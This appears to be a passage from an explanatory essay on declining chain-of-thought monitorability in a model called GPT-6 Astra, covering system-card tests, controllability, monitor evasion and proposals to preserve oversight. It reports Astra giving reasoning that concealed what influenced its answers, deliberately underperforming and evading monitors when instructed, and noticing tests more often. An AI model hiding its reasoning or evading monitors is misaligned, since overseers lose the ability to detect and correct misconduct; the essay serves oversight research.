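OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence for the decline in monitorability. OpenAI used the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* and some later ones. In each test, Astra did a task, and a monitor based on the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol answered a question about what Astra had done. OpenAI varied what the monitor could read and compared the monitor's scores with those for Sol doing the same tasks.

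| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a narrower gap for long reasoning |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the decline in the first row came from shorter reasoning. Astra often omitted or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed, and it produced little or no reasoning more often than Sol did. In several tests, the gap between the two largely closed when OpenAI compared long reasoning chains of similar length.

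The gap remained on "Patient opinion", a test about health questions. The information that OpenAI had inserted changed Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of it. Astra's final answers did acknowledge the inserted information more often than Sol's did, so a doctor who read only the reply could have learned something that the reasoning left out.

OpenAI also found that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer. OpenAI has no plans to offer a mode without reasoning, but the result weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning.

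Another set of tests measured controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. OpenAI treats high controllability as an early warning, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to disguise it. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When asked to think about anything except a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then answered the question correctly.

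*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares controllability and monitorability across 12 models and reports that the relationship between them depends on the kind of instruction and the kind of monitoring test, so controllability is not a simple substitute for monitorability.

Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test. In one set of sabotage tasks, a specialised monitor that could read both reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning.

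OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability a "core goal" and stresses that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. The decline in the table, however, appeared when nobody had asked Astra to hide anything.

OpenAI justified the release by pointing to Astra's better behaviour. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misconduct, compared with 73 of Sol's. This is encouraging, but an automated monitor produced the flags, so the comparison also depends on how easy each model is to monitor. Astra's reasoning also showed signs of thinking it might be in a test more often than Sol's did, in 9.6% of cases compared with 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded the cases where either model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags.

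### What outsiders inferred about its design

Shortly before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses a looped design. According to Fortune (2026), this alarmed safety researchers because part of the model's reasoning would not appear in ordinary language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

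In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture changes do not account for the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text by grading it. It found that controllability and the ability to answer without written reasoning both increased during training, and it was still investigating why. These statements do not settle whether the architecture contributed to the shorter reasoning.

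The link between looping and Astra's lower monitorability is therefore an inference by outsiders. Sify reports that the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka considers it much weaker than some headlines suggest. Wang and colleagues' comparison of looped and ordinary models partly supports his view, as does evidence from other companies. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, although its reasoning remains legible and informative. A general increase in ability could explain part of the trend without any new architecture.

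Critics mostly accepted OpenAI's measurements but were more pessimistic about what they meant. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year reasoning text will very probably be unable to do the job that developers now give it. OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence in detecting misconduct with its current monitors if future models decline by a similar amount. It says it "will not accept further degradation" beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well, and it has promised more detail.

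### Proposals to preserve readability

One group of proposals would change what training rewards. Anwar and colleagues start from a limit on what any monitor can gain from reading a chain of thought. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and Y the property of the output that the monitor looks for. If δ is the most that reading Z can add to the accuracy of an ideal monitor, then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

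where I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the property beyond what the prompt already reveals. If the reasoning reveals nothing more about the heading's influence, even a perfect monitor gains nothing from reading it. A positive value is no guarantee either, because a real monitor may be unable to extract the information.

Anwar and colleagues therefore propose an extra reward for reasoning that makes the model's own output more predictable. For each question, the model writes 16 chains of thought. The reward is higher when an output is much more likely after its own chain than after the average chain. In their experiments, this kept the reasoning legible and made it cover more of what led to the output. They note that a model could earn the reward by copying its output into the reasoning, although they did not see this happen. The reward does not target any particular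 fault, so the extra information might concern the patient's age rather than the heading.

A developer could instead avoid designs that hide more of the computation. This would sacrifice some speed and possibly some capability, and a company has little reason to accept that loss if its competitors don't. Davies and Bearman hope their proposed disclosures would help, since each company could see whether the others were also preserving monitorability. They admit that Astra is a discouraging case. OpenAI disclosed the decline in monitorability, drew considerable criticism and released the model anyway.

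OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read activations, which would work even if a model wrote nothing. Ferreira and colleagues' experiment with probes showed that such monitors can be effective but need examples of the fault in advance. Developers who relied on them would keep some oversight but lose text that a nurse or patient could read.

In *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, Watts and Sokol (2026) propose building the monitoring signal into the model. Many large models already send each token through only a few of their many components, called experts. Watts and Sokol would train specific experts and larger modules to hold capabilities such as virology, hacking or deception, so that a monitor could see which ones the model was using. If modules for virology and deception were active together, for example, the monitor could raise an alarm or switch one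 of them off.

The signal would not depend on what the model wrote, and it could be cheaper than having another language model read the reasoning, which in some cases adds about 20% to the cost of running a model. Watts and Sokol expect the loss of capability to be tolerable, but they report no measurements of their design and propose experiments to find out. Knowledge might also leak from one module into others, and a developer might have to adopt the design from the start of training.

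This design is meant to catch dangerous capabilities, so it would do little to help the hoarse patient. A monitor might show that a medical module had processed her letter, but that would be true of every letter the hospital received, so it wouldn't show whether the heading had determined the mark.
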